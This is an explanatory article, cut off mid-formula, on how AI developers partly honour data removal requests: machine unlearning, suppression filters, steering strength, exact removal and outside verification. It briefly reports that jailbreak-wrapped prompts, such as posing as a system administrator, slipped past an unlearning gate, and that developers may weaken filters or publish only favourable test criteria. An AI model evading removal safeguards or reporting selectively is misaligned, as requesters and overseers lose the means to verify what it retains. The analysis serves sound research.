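# Partial compliance with removal requests by AI developers

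## What does it mean for a model to honor a removal request in part?

An AI developer partially complies with a removal request when it does some, but not all, of what another party has asked it to do about material in a model. A removal request is a demand that the developer delete specified data, or the influence of that data, from a model or from a service built on the model. A restriction demand, by contrast, is a demand that the model stop producing a kind of output, regardless of what it has learned. Developers can usually comply by degrees, because they can set how strongly a model avoids the material, how much related material the restriction covers, where it applies and how long it lasts. A developer's compliance level is how fully it carries out the request on all these counts.

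### Who asks, and on what grounds

Many requests come from private individuals. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete personal data about them. Machine learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed. Developers have set up procedures anyway. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information about them out of the chatbot's answers. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest,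 considering factors such as whether the person has a public role and how old the information is.

Authors, newspapers and music publishers rely on copyright instead. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of news publishers that have sued AI companies or signed deals with them. Its newest entries in early November 2026 included Canadian publishers suing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. European law adds a duty that applies before any lawsuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects rights holders who opt out of having their works mined for data (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025, *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*).

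Governments and safety researchers worry about models that could help someone make a weapon, and some have proposed removing the dangerous knowledge. It is hard to decide how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum. The case for deleting illegal material, such as sexual images of children, is simpler because the data itself is harmful. People also complain about what other users make with a model. Google, for example, lets adults report images or videos of themselves that someone generated in its Gemini app without their consent.

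### Why deleting the file is not enough

An engineer can delete a record from a database because it is stored in a known place. A language model has no such place for each training example. It consists of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. During training, software runs passages of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the model predicts the text better. Each passage changes a great many weights, and each weight ends up combining the effects of many passages. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in the weights and cut it out.

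Anthropic gives a similar explanation to people who make privacy requests. It says its models "do not store text like a database" and do not go back to the training data after training. The company adds that this limits its ability to find training data about a particular person. This confuses the difficulty of finding information in the model with the difficulty of finding it in the training data. Unlike the model, the training data consists of files that an engineer can search, although finding every passage about one person in a collection that large is hard.

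A developer can delete a source file without removing what a model learned from it. In July 2026, a federal judge in California approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries, and several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, and that the company has stated that neither downloaded collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. If a released model had learned from those files, destroying them would not have changed its weights.

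Researchers define a fuller response by dividing the training data into a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as before. The cleanest way to remove the forget set's influence is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. The new model, called the retrained reference, is the standard for full removal. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that retraining is seldom practical for large language models because the training data is too large and outside auditors cannot get access to it. Unlearning is a substitute that requires less computation, in which developers change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the forget set.

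Marino and colleagues give a formal version. Call the original model M, the forget set D_f, the retain set D_r and the training procedure A. Then A(D_r) is the retrained reference, and U(M; D_f, D_r) is what an unlearning procedure U makes of the original model. Both procedures involve chance, so each yields a spread of possible models. U is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set of outcomes B,

Pr[U(M; D_f, D_r) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ B] + δ,

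and if the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero the two spreads coincide, and the unlearning is exact. Anything else is approximate. Degrees of removal are therefore part of the definition, and ε looks like the natural number for two parties to bargain over. Unfortunately nobody can measure it directly for a large model. Researchers fall back on proxies, such as test scores and simulated privacy attacks.

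Even after full removal, a model may reproduce some of the removed text and show some knowledge of its contents. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes results from MUSE-Books, a benchmark that uses a set of books as the forget set. The original model scored 99.70 for reproducing the books' wording and 47.12 for knowledge of their contents. A reference model retrained without the books still scored 14.45 and 30.29, probably through a mix of lucky prediction and knowledge from other sources. Gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method that trains the model to get the forget set wrong, brought both scores down to 0.00. That would satisfy a requester who insisted on zero, but it also reduced the score on retained material from 69.13 to 0.00, which left the model useless.

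### Removal and suppression

Requesters see only a model's answers, and a developer can change those without making the model unlearn anything. Suppression means keeping material out of a model's outputs while it remains in the weights. Developers do this with guardrails, which can be filters on prompts or answers, standing instructions added to every conversation, or refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's privacy procedure offers suppression. If a request succeeds, the information should no longer appear in ChatGPT's responses, but OpenAI makes no promise there about the weights.

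Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are separate goals and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A filter suppresses material without removing it, so an unusual prompt may still draw it out, and a filter would probably not satisfy a statute that required removal of the data itself. Conversely, a model can produce a phone number that was never in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, of the sort visitors take at Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model generates a figure that a court might well find too close to the original. Users can also undo a removal by pasting the missing material into a prompt.

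A developer that uses a filter to suppress material may need to keep the material the requester wants removed, because the filter has to detect whatever it blocks.

Marino and colleagues propose reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that change the weights and treating guardrails as a separate subject. This distinction is useful, but a method can change the weights and still only suppress the material. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and later work supports them to some extent. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that methods which look successful in a model's outputs may leave its internal representations, the activity patterns that encode what it is processing, close to those of the original. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found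 that stronger unlearning made unlearned material less likely to resurface during a conversation, but attributes this mainly to more rigid behavior rather than real erasure. A developer that says it has "unlearned" a book may therefore have done little more than make the model less likely to discuss it.

### Four ways to stop short

Suppose a novelist finds that a chatbot will recite long passages of her book, and she asks the developer to make it stop. This is a restriction demand, whereas a removal request would ask the developer to take the book out of the model altogether. The developer replies that it has complied, which could mean many things.

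A developer asked to remove a book can choose measures of different strength. It might block only answers that match several hundred words of the book in a row, in which case the chatbot could still recite the book a page at a time. It might block much shorter matches, or train the model to refuse whenever a user asks for a passage. Or it might try to make the model unlearn the book, gently or aggressively.

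Scope is the question of what counts as the book. Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to forget particular sequences of text from requests to forget an entity, such as a person or a book, with everything the model has learned about it. Forgetting an entity is much harder, because knowledge of one thing is connected to knowledge of others. The novelist may mean only the text of the first edition, or she may also mean the translations, the sequel, the extracts in reviews, and even the plot and characters. A wider scope is not always better, because US copyright protects her expression but not her ideas, and it leaves room for criticism and parody. According to Bogen and colleagues, no unlearning method can distinguish fair use from infringement, so a developer that interpreted the request broadly would also block a student who wanted to discuss the ending.

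A restriction can also be partial in reach, covering only some products, countries or classes of user. The developer might filter its own chatbot but not its API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their software. In 2025, Google withdrew its model Gemma from AI Studio, a tool for developers, but left it available through the API, as VentureBeat reported. It did so after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had fabricated criminal allegations against her, an accusation made in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). Blackburn was not satisfied and wrote to the company again.

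A restriction can also apply only to users in certain countries, which is called geoblocking. Google typically removes or restricts content worldwide if it breaks the company's own policies, but only in the country concerned if it breaks only a local law. The novelist's book might be blocked in France but freely quoted in Canada, or blocked for free users but not for business customers. If the developer has published the model's weights, a filter on its own service doesn't affect the copies that other people run.

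Duration is easy to overlook because the problem looks fixed when the developer responds, but developers often replace their models. A filter on the chatbot works only while someone keeps it on and up to date. Unlearning changes one set of weights, so if the book is still in the training data, the next model will learn it again. OpenAI's help page on personal data does not mention later versions.

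These four dimensions do not add up to a single score. One developer might unlearn the novel thoroughly in its current model but do nothing about the successor, while another might run a shallow filter across every product for years. Which has done more depends on what the novelist cares about. Official counts do not help her much either. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 "in whole or in part". These figures concern user data in general, not removal from models, but the wording shows how full and partial deletions can be counted together.

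### Who sets the level

Often the developer alone decides how much of a request to honor. OpenAI judges each privacy request on its circumstances. Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in its models' outputs and warns that correction may not always be possible. Someone who finds the result inadequate can complain to a data protection authority, but only after the developer has chosen what to do, usually without saying what else it could have done.

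A developer and requester can negotiate the level of compliance between themselves, as Anthropic and a group of music publishers did over guardrails for song lyrics. Regulators and courts can also set or supervise it. At the extreme, a regulator may seek the deletion of an entire model, known as algorithmic disgorgement. More often, the legal standard is a matter of degree. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "as far as technically feasible". Bogen and colleagues recommend a similar standard for unlearning, in which judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps and don't expect perfect results. This standard suits the technology, but it doesn't guarantee the novelist the result she wanted for her book.

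No publicly known agreement, settlement or order sets a number for how strongly a developer must suppress material inside a model. Such a number might specify how strongly an unlearning procedure changes the weights, or it might specify a steering strength, which is how far the developer shifts the model's internal activity away from the forget set while the model runs. The public deals concern how well guardrails work or content moderation targets. A confidential license could contain such a number.

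Partial removal is technically possible. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove mathematical skill from a model at different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. At a low rate, the model still solved 41 of the 150 problems it was supposed to lose. At the rate the researchers chose, it solved 37, and at a higher one it solved 28 but its other abilities suffered more damage. A learning rate would probably make a poor contract term, though, because two developers could agree to the same rate and still remove different amounts of skill. In the same experiment, with the rate held constant, the number of problems solved ranged from 37 to 44 depending on how many blocks of weights the procedure updated.

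## How does a developer set the strength of removal?

A developer can adjust the strength of a removal while training the model, while the model runs, or when a filter checks a finished answer. At each point, the developer can raise or lower at least one number. These numbers control the strength of the intervention, but how much the model loses also depends on many other factors. Full removal requires a model that never learned from the forget set, or one built so that an engineer can take out the part that did, and both are expensive.

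### Weighing what to lose against what to keep

Most unlearning is further training. Training works on the loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient ascent, the crude method that left a model useless on the MUSE-Books benchmark, raises it on the forget set. To limit the damage, developers usually add a second term for the retain set. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, write the total as

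L = L_forget + r · L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. L_retain falls as the model gets better at predicting the retain set or, in another version, as its predictions there move closer to those of the original model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total small, so the retain weight r determines which term has more influence when the two conflict. With a large r, the model keeps its abilities but may also keep some of the forget set.

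Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, use a single share between 0 and 1. The share goes to raising the loss on the forget set, and the rest goes to lowering it on the retain set. How often these two aims conflict depends on the data. If the share is one half and both sets affect the model's weights in similar ways, the two aims nearly cancel and the model barely changes. If the sets affect the weights in unrelated ways, training can raise the loss on the forget set with little effect on the retain set. Chang and Khanna prove this for a simplified version of training. They also show, for a small image network, that examples the network memorized for their unusual features are easier to remove than examples that share strong patterns. If that carries over to language models, a setting that removes the invented names in a novel could leave its more conventional plot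 almost untouched.

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one weight was changed at a time. The method tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a seven-billion-parameter model by moving its internal activity on dangerous text toward its activity on nearby harmless text. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25. The last column is for general questions asked straight after a hazardous one.

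| Setting | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | General knowledge after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget weight 0 | 64.7 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Forget weight 0.003 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 54.4 |
| Default weights (retain weight 260) | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Retain weight 80 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| Retain weight 0 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |

The weights have no natural scale. A forget weight of 0.003 does almost nothing. Cutting the retain weight by two thirds barely changes the first two scores but takes nearly 14 points off the last column, a drop that a developer testing only general knowledge would miss. Ling and colleagues describe a similar problem with RMU, an older method that pushes a model's internal activity away from the hazardous topic. After RMU, the model could still say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface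 about biosecurity. A stronger setting may therefore harm people with innocent questions near the removed topic, such as biology students.

A single score for the trade-off between removal and retained performance can favor removing too much. Wang and colleagues divide a model's performance on retained material by its remaining recall of the forget set, and they treat a higher ratio as a better balance. On reworded questions about a small forget set, their method, PERMU, scored 3.14, while the reference model, retrained without the data, scored 2.32. A model that beats the reference on this ratio recalls less than a model that never saw the data, so a developer who relies on the ratio has no reason to stop at the reference's level of recall.

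Wang and colleagues found that after unlearning with six existing methods, the models still assigned average probabilities of up to about 17% to paraphrases of the answers that were meant to be removed. A developer can therefore increase the strength of removal until the model stops producing the exact sentences and still leave their content easy to get in other words.

### Aiming for a target band

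Developers rarely have a model retrained without the forget set (the data to be removed) to compare against. Qiu and colleagues therefore define the goal for language models without one, saying that the model should no longer have the forget set memorized and should preserve everything else. This definition doesn't specify how high the loss on the forget set should go. Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point either, and keeps raising the loss for as long as the developer runs it.

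Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, proposes a stopping region. The idea is that a model should find forgotten text about as hard to predict as similar text it never saw. Before unlearning starts, the developer runs the original model on a collection of such unseen text and records the losses. Each passage in the forget set then gets its own target band, taken from unseen passages that resemble it in features such as length and the original model's loss. For news articles, Yao set the bottom of the band at the median loss of the comparison passages and the top at the 90th percentile. Unlearning then minimizes

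L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ h(aᵢ − sᵢ) + γ · h(sᵢ − bᵢ) ] + λ‖θ‖².

Here sᵢ is the model's current average loss per token on passage i, where a token is a word or part of one. The bottom and top of the passage's band are aᵢ and bᵢ, and n is the number of passages in the batch. The function h is a smooth hinge, h(u) = τ · log(1 + exp(u/τ)), which is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above zero. The constant τ sets how sharply h bends.

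The first term is large when the loss is below the band, so it penalizes insufficient forgetting. The second is large when the loss is above the band, so it penalizes excessive forgetting, and γ sets its weight relative to the first. When γ is zero, the band has no upper limit. In the last term, θ is a small set of added weights, the only ones the method trains, and λ sets the penalty on large values of θ.

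Yao illustrates this with an invented answer on which the model's loss is 0.4, meaning that it gives each correct token a probability of about 67% on average. The band runs from a loss of 1.4 to 2.2, or a probability of about 25% to 11%. With the settings Yao used for news (τ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5), the upward push on the loss has a strength of 0.98 at first, compared with a constant 1 under gradient ascent. It shrinks to 0.08 when the loss reaches 1.8, the middle of the band. At a loss of 3.0 it is −0.48, so training brings the loss back down.

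Yao tested the method on MUSE-News, a benchmark whose forget set consists of news articles. The score for reproducing the articles' wording fell from 57.4 to 20.7. The score for knowledge the model was supposed to lose fell from 64.1 to 45.8, and the score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 54.1 to 38.7. The method was selective about wording, but on this run it removed wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate, 28%. A competing method, SimNPO, did about as well on all three scores.

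These figures come from a single run, and other runs show that the same settings don't guarantee the same result. Training involves chance, which a number called the random seed controls. Yao repeated the procedure with three seeds and checked 200 passages from the forget set each time. After 50 steps with the first seed, 28% of the passages were still below their bands and 56% had overshot. After 50 steps with the second seed and otherwise identical settings, 93% were still below. Even at the better stopping point Yao picked for the first seed, only about one passage in eight was inside its band.

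A developer can check the results and choose when to stop, as Yao recommends. An agreement could then refer to the share of passages that reach the band, which is closer to what a requester wants than a number of training steps. But somebody would have to choose the comparison text, and a collection that the model predicts easily lowers the target. Yao also warns that the band "does not certify removal of training-data influence", because other signs can show that a model trained on a passage even when its loss on that passage is right.

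### Steering the model while it runs

Changing a model's weights fixes the strength of removal until the developer trains the model again. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt.

The developer first sorts the forget set into topics, using a small separate program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its subject. It then runs the texts on each topic through the language model and records their hidden states, the longer lists of numbers that represent each text at one layer of the model. The average hidden state for a topic roughly represents that topic within the model. The developer also computes the average hidden state for the retain set, r.

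When a user sends a prompt x, a similarity gate compares it with each topic. The set of matching topics is

K(x) = { j : sim(cⱼ, φ(x)) ≥ τ_g },

where φ(x) is the list of numbers for the prompt, cⱼ is the center of topic j, and τ_g is a threshold, 0.55 in the main tests. If no topic matches, the model answers as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the hidden states of the matching topics into p and subtracts whatever p has in common with the retain set:

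v = p − (p·r / ‖r‖²) r.

It stretches or shrinks v to the typical length of a hidden state, which gives v̂, and then turns the model's current hidden state h away from it:

h′ = (h − α v̂) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − α v̂‖.

The steering strength α is the fraction of v̂ that GUARD-IT subtracts. The fraction on the right restores the original length, because changes in length tend to disrupt later layers. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (5, 0). Setting α to 0 leaves h unchanged. With α at 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4), and restoring the length gives about (2.2, 4.5), a turn of 10 degrees. With α at 1, the result is about (−2.2, 4.5), a turn of 63 degrees.

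Turani and colleagues point out that a developer can choose the steering strength, α, at deployment or even for each query, without retraining or storing several versions of the model. The same model could run at different strengths for different countries or subscribers. They tried ten values on a small Llama model. As α increased, the model revealed less of the forget set, while its score on other material stayed at 0.60 because the gate prevented steering on unrelated prompts. However, stronger steering worsened the quality of answers about the forgotten topic. At an α of 0.2, steering at a well-chosen layer kept a fluency score of at least 0.80, but from 0.3 upward the score fell to between 0.60 and 0.70 at all of the first twelve layers.

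To test whether the steering added anything to the gate, the researchers built a version in which the same gate only inserted an instruction to refuse. They tested this version and GUARD-IT on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, with 1% of the material as the forget set. GUARD-IT scored 0.68, the gated refusal 0.13, and the retrained reference 0.62, where a higher score means more was forgotten.

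The gap arises partly because the score depends on the probability the model gives to the true answer, which a refusal instruction leaves mostly unchanged. But GUARD-IT also did better when the researchers measured how much of the true answers' wording they could recover, with an overlap of 0.50 against 0.80 for the refusal instruction. A reliable refusal may be enough for someone who only wants a chatbot to stop reciting a passage, but the difference matters more to someone who fears that an attacker will extract private data.

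Whatever its score, GUARD-IT only suppresses content, and Turani and colleagues state that "the forgotten content stays in the parameters". Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering, and an engineer who deletes the stored topic directions gets the original model back. The directions come from the forget set, so the developer has to protect them too. GUARD-IT is therefore useful mainly to companies that keep their weights private.

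The same settings also produce different results in different models. In one test, researchers asked about a fictional author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The output of a model with three billion weights described the mother as a florist and the father as a chef. A model with eight billion weights produced the correct answer despite the steering.

MUSE-News allows a rough comparison with H2DF. The first two rows below are Yao's results, and the last two are from Turani and colleagues, who used a somewhat different set-up.

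| Model | Reproducing the wording | Knowledge to lose | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4 | 64.1 | 54.1 |
| H2DF | 20.7 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| GUARD-IT | 19.9 | 0.7 | 55.3 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |

Both methods come close to the reference on wording, but on knowledge GUARD-IT removes too much and the other method too little. A model trained without the articles would still answer a third of the questions correctly, while GUARD-IT suppresses nearly all of the answers. A newspaper might be pleased with this, but users would lose facts that the newspaper doesn't own.

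### Choosing a filter's threshold

An output filter scores each answer on how closely it matches the restricted material and blocks the answer if the score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the strength of removal by moving this threshold. Lowering it lets less restricted material through but blocks more acceptable answers, and raising it does the reverse.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, and 1,000 of them contain a passage from the novelist's book. The developer considers two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1.

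| Threshold | Passages blocked | Passages missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 950 | 50 | 1,980 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter misses 30% of the passages but wrongly blocks only one harmless answer in a thousand. At 0.6, it misses 5% and wrongly blocks one in fifty. The lower threshold stops 250 more passages a day but also blocks 1,881 more harmless answers, about 7.5 for each extra passage. The novelist will prefer 0.6 because the mistakes don't affect her, but the developer will probably prefer 0.9 because its customers see them.

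When the material is rare, a stricter filter blocks more harmless answers for each extra passage it stops. If only 100 of the 100,000 answers contained a passage, moving from 0.9 to 0.6 would stop 25 more passages and block about 1,900 more harmless answers, or 76 for each passage. A strict filter for something users rarely ask about can therefore block far more harmless answers than restricted ones, even if it blocks only a small share of the harmless answers.

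GUARD-IT's gate is a real example of a similar check, although it checks prompts rather than answers. In one test, Turani and colleagues found that it responded to 86% of questions about the forget set and 1% of unrelated ones. At those rates, it would catch 860 of the 1,000 relevant prompts in the invented traffic above and interfere with 990 harmless ones. When the researchers wrapped the questions in common jailbreaks, such as a claim to be the system administrator, the gate caught 74%. When they set the threshold at 0.3 or below, the gate responded to so many prompts that strong steering damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects. When they removed the gate and used a single steering direction in place of the separate topics, the small model's score on other material fell from 0.60 to zero.

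A threshold is meaningful only for the program that produces the scores. Turani and colleagues used 0.55 for TOFU and 0.5 for a set of books, and the gate worked about as well when they replaced its measure of meaning with one that counts shared words. If a developer and a publisher agreed on "a threshold of 0.6", the developer could keep that threshold and still weaken the filter by changing the scoring program. An agreed limit on the share of passages missed, measured on a test set that both sides accept, would be harder to evade, though the publisher would still need a way to check the result from outside.

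### Exact removal and what it costs

At the strongest setting, the forget set has no influence left on the model. Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to retrain only part of it.

The best-known method is SISA, which divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their answers. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the models whose shards contained the data. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but the developer has more models to train and keep, and each learns from less data.

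Requests also tend to affect many shards. A request naming 20 records scattered at random over ten shards will affect almost nine of them on average, so sharding saves very little. *IDSISA* (2026) describes grouping the data by its influence on the model, so that a typical request affects four or five shards out of ten instead of eight or nine. Its tests used small networks for images and sequences, which are very different from a chatbot.

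Another approach is to record the training run and replay it without the deleted records. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah (2025) trained an existing language model with 2.8 billion weights on 20,256 more records, then replayed the run without a random 5% of them. Every weight matched the corresponding weight from a separate run in which the deleted records had no effect on training. Removal can't be more exact than this, but the replay took almost as long as the original run (3,136 seconds compared with 3,183).

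The replay has to start before the first deleted record appears, so if a request covers m records scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer must repeat on average about m/(m + 1) of the training. That is half for one record, 95% for 20 and 99.9% for the 1,013 in the experiment. The method saves time when the deleted records all come late in training. In a smaller test of that kind, Abdullah had to repeat only 41% of the steps. The developer also needs a full record of the run and a copy of the model saved before the deleted data came in, so the method doesn't work on a model whose training wasn't recorded.

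Abdullah's experiments also show that exact removal is ambiguous. Two runs used the same remaining data, but one left the deleted records' places empty and the other closed the gaps, and they produced different weights. "The model trained without this book" can therefore describe more than one model, so two parties who agree on exact removal still have to specify which one they mean.

For simpler predictors, deletion can work by subtraction. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues at Meta (2026) store summaries of the training data from which software can subtract a record's contribution. In tests on 15 small tasks, they assumed that one deletion in 200 would force a complete rebuild. Even so, deletion was 4 to 483 times faster than SISA-style retraining on tasks with few categories. One version removes only a record's label, such as the name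 of its category, and keeps the record itself. Removing both reduces accuracy more. Exact deletion can therefore be narrow in scope, since a developer could remove the label perfectly and keep the rest of the record.

The most developed option for language models is a modular design. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public text. Each owner of other data then trains a separate module on that data, while the public part stays fixed. A component called a router selects which modules handle each piece of text. Removing a module guarantees that the model loses all influence of the data behind it, with no further training. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks.

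Whether this flexibility lowers performance depends on the comparison. A version with four modules averaged 47.8 on a range of tests. A conventional model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but took twice as much computation to train. With equal computation, the conventional model scored 46.3, slightly below the modular one. Running a modular model takes more computation. A later version with three modules needed 2.5 times as much per answer as an ordinary model with seven billion weights, though it also scored higher.

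The bigger limitation for most requesters is that a module covers a whole dataset. A newspaper with its own module could withdraw everything at once, for instance when a license runs out, but a journalist who wanted one article removed would have to wait for someone to retrain the module without it. The guarantee also covers only the copies in that module, so if the public part included reprints of the article from other websites, the model would still have learned from it.

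*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes models that store what they memorize about each training example under a separate key, so that deleting the key removes the example at once. This takes extra memory, and the evidence that the example is gone comes from simulated privacy attacks, not a formal guarantee.

*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognizes the same person in images from different cameras and lets the developer apply removal by turning off part of the model. The model's core learns only from the people who remain, while an added branch learns from everyone. With the branch off, three kinds of privacy attack could not distinguish the core from a retrained model. The developer must know whom to remove before training starts, so a later request about someone already in the core needs a different solution.

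In the same study, a model retrained without any images of one person still matched new pictures of them correctly 96.8% of the time, because it had learned to recognize people in general. A person who wanted to stop that would need a restriction as well as removal. The developer also keeps the branch that learned from the deleted images, and switching it on restores everything that was kept out of the core.

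## Can an outsider tell which level was chosen?

An outsider can usually estimate how often a model produces restricted material, but it is much harder to tell which setting led to that result or whether the developer removed anything from the weights. How much more a checker can learn depends on access, and Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, distinguish three levels, each of which includes the one before. A checker may see only what the released model produces, may also have the model from before the removal, or may see the weights and calculations of both models. The novelist with a chatbot account has less access than any of these, because a chatbot normally shows her its words but not the probabilities behind them.

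### Counting leaks in the answers

Anyone with an account can send prompts and count the answers that contain the material. Suppose the novelist draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection of ways to ask for a passage, and the chatbot never produces a passage. If the true leak rate is p and the answers are independent, the probability of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives about the same limit, so she would need about 3,000 prompts without a leak to lower it to 0.1%.

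Quite different levels can produce a clean result. A model that leaks on one prompt in 1,000 would pass the 300-prompt test 74% of the time, and one that leaks on five in 1,000 would pass it 22% of the time. If the novelist finds three leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer has loosened a restriction between two versions, so that the leak rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The number of prompts to send to each version is roughly

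n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two leak rates. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For 1% and 2%, the answer is about 2,300 prompts per version.

| Leak rates to tell apart | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
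| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Large differences are easy to detect. The novelist's two filter thresholds missed 30% and 5% of her passages, and a few dozen prompts to each version would usually be enough to tell them apart, if each prompt would have drawn out a passage without the filter. Most private complainants could not detect small adjustments to an already strict setting.

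These figures hold only for the kind of prompt sampled and the version tested. If the novelist samples requests to continue a paragraph, she learns nothing about requests to translate one. GUARD-IT's gate, for example, missed more questions about its forget set when they came inside jailbreaks. The developer may also replace the model the day after the test. But an outsider can repeat the count in each country, on each product and after each release, so this simple method is a good way to check where a restriction applies and how long it lasts.

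A low leak rate doesn't show whether the developer used a strict filter, trained the model to refuse, or made it unlearn the book. The difference matters to someone who asked for removal, because a model can pass any test of its outputs while retaining the material, as Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting*.

Developers can also run such tests themselves and publish the results. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a model can meet one criterion for unlearning and fail another, so a developer could report only the criteria its model meets. A requester who receives a single favorable score therefore has reason to ask who chose the test.

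### Membership inference and its missing reference

Published models and some commercial services also reveal the probability that the model gives to each word. A checker can use these probabilities for membership inference, which estimates whether a developer trained a model on particular data. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than similar text outside it. The checker therefore measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on the passages in the removal request and on comparison passages from outside the training data. If the losses are similar, the requested passages no longer stand out from text the model wasn't trained on.

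Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, while a value near 0 or 1 means it separates the groups almost perfectly. Many researchers take a result near 0.5 after unlearning as a sign of success.

A passage can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to training. A standard rental contract is easier for a model to predict than an experimental poem, even if the model has seen neither. A fair test therefore needs comparison passages that are about as hard to predict as the requested ones would be for a model that never saw them. The match can be checked by running the test on a retrained reference, where the result should be 0.5.

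Gulati and Wunder did this with two small language models and two collections of text, scientific abstracts and book extracts. They fine-tuned each model (gave it extra training) on 1,000 records from a collection, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of those records to make a reference. On the abstracts, the membership test gave the references an AUC of about 0.47, which is acceptably close to chance. On the books, it gave 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for the other, so it would have failed a developer that had done everything the requester asked.

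The comparison books probably caused the AUC of 0.257, because they came from a different population than the requested books. The AUC rose to 0.523 when the researchers replaced them with unused books from the same pool as the requested ones. They tried this on only one of the two models, and only after they had seen the problem, so the result is good evidence only for that case. An unsuitable comparison set could also cause the opposite error, giving a score of 0.5 to a model that still retains everything.

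A complainant almost never has a reference model retrained without the disputed material, and the developer would have to build one. Gulati and Wunder could build one because they controlled a short round of fine-tuning on known records. Nobody is likely to pay for a reference for material that a large chatbot learned in its main training, and without one, a membership score is weak evidence either way.

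### Measuring how far the model has moved

With copies of the model from before and after the removal, a checker can get closer to the compliance level. Gulati and Wunder use a measure called the targeted shift fraction. On the forget set it is

TSF = (L_unlearned − L_original) / (L_retrained − L_original),

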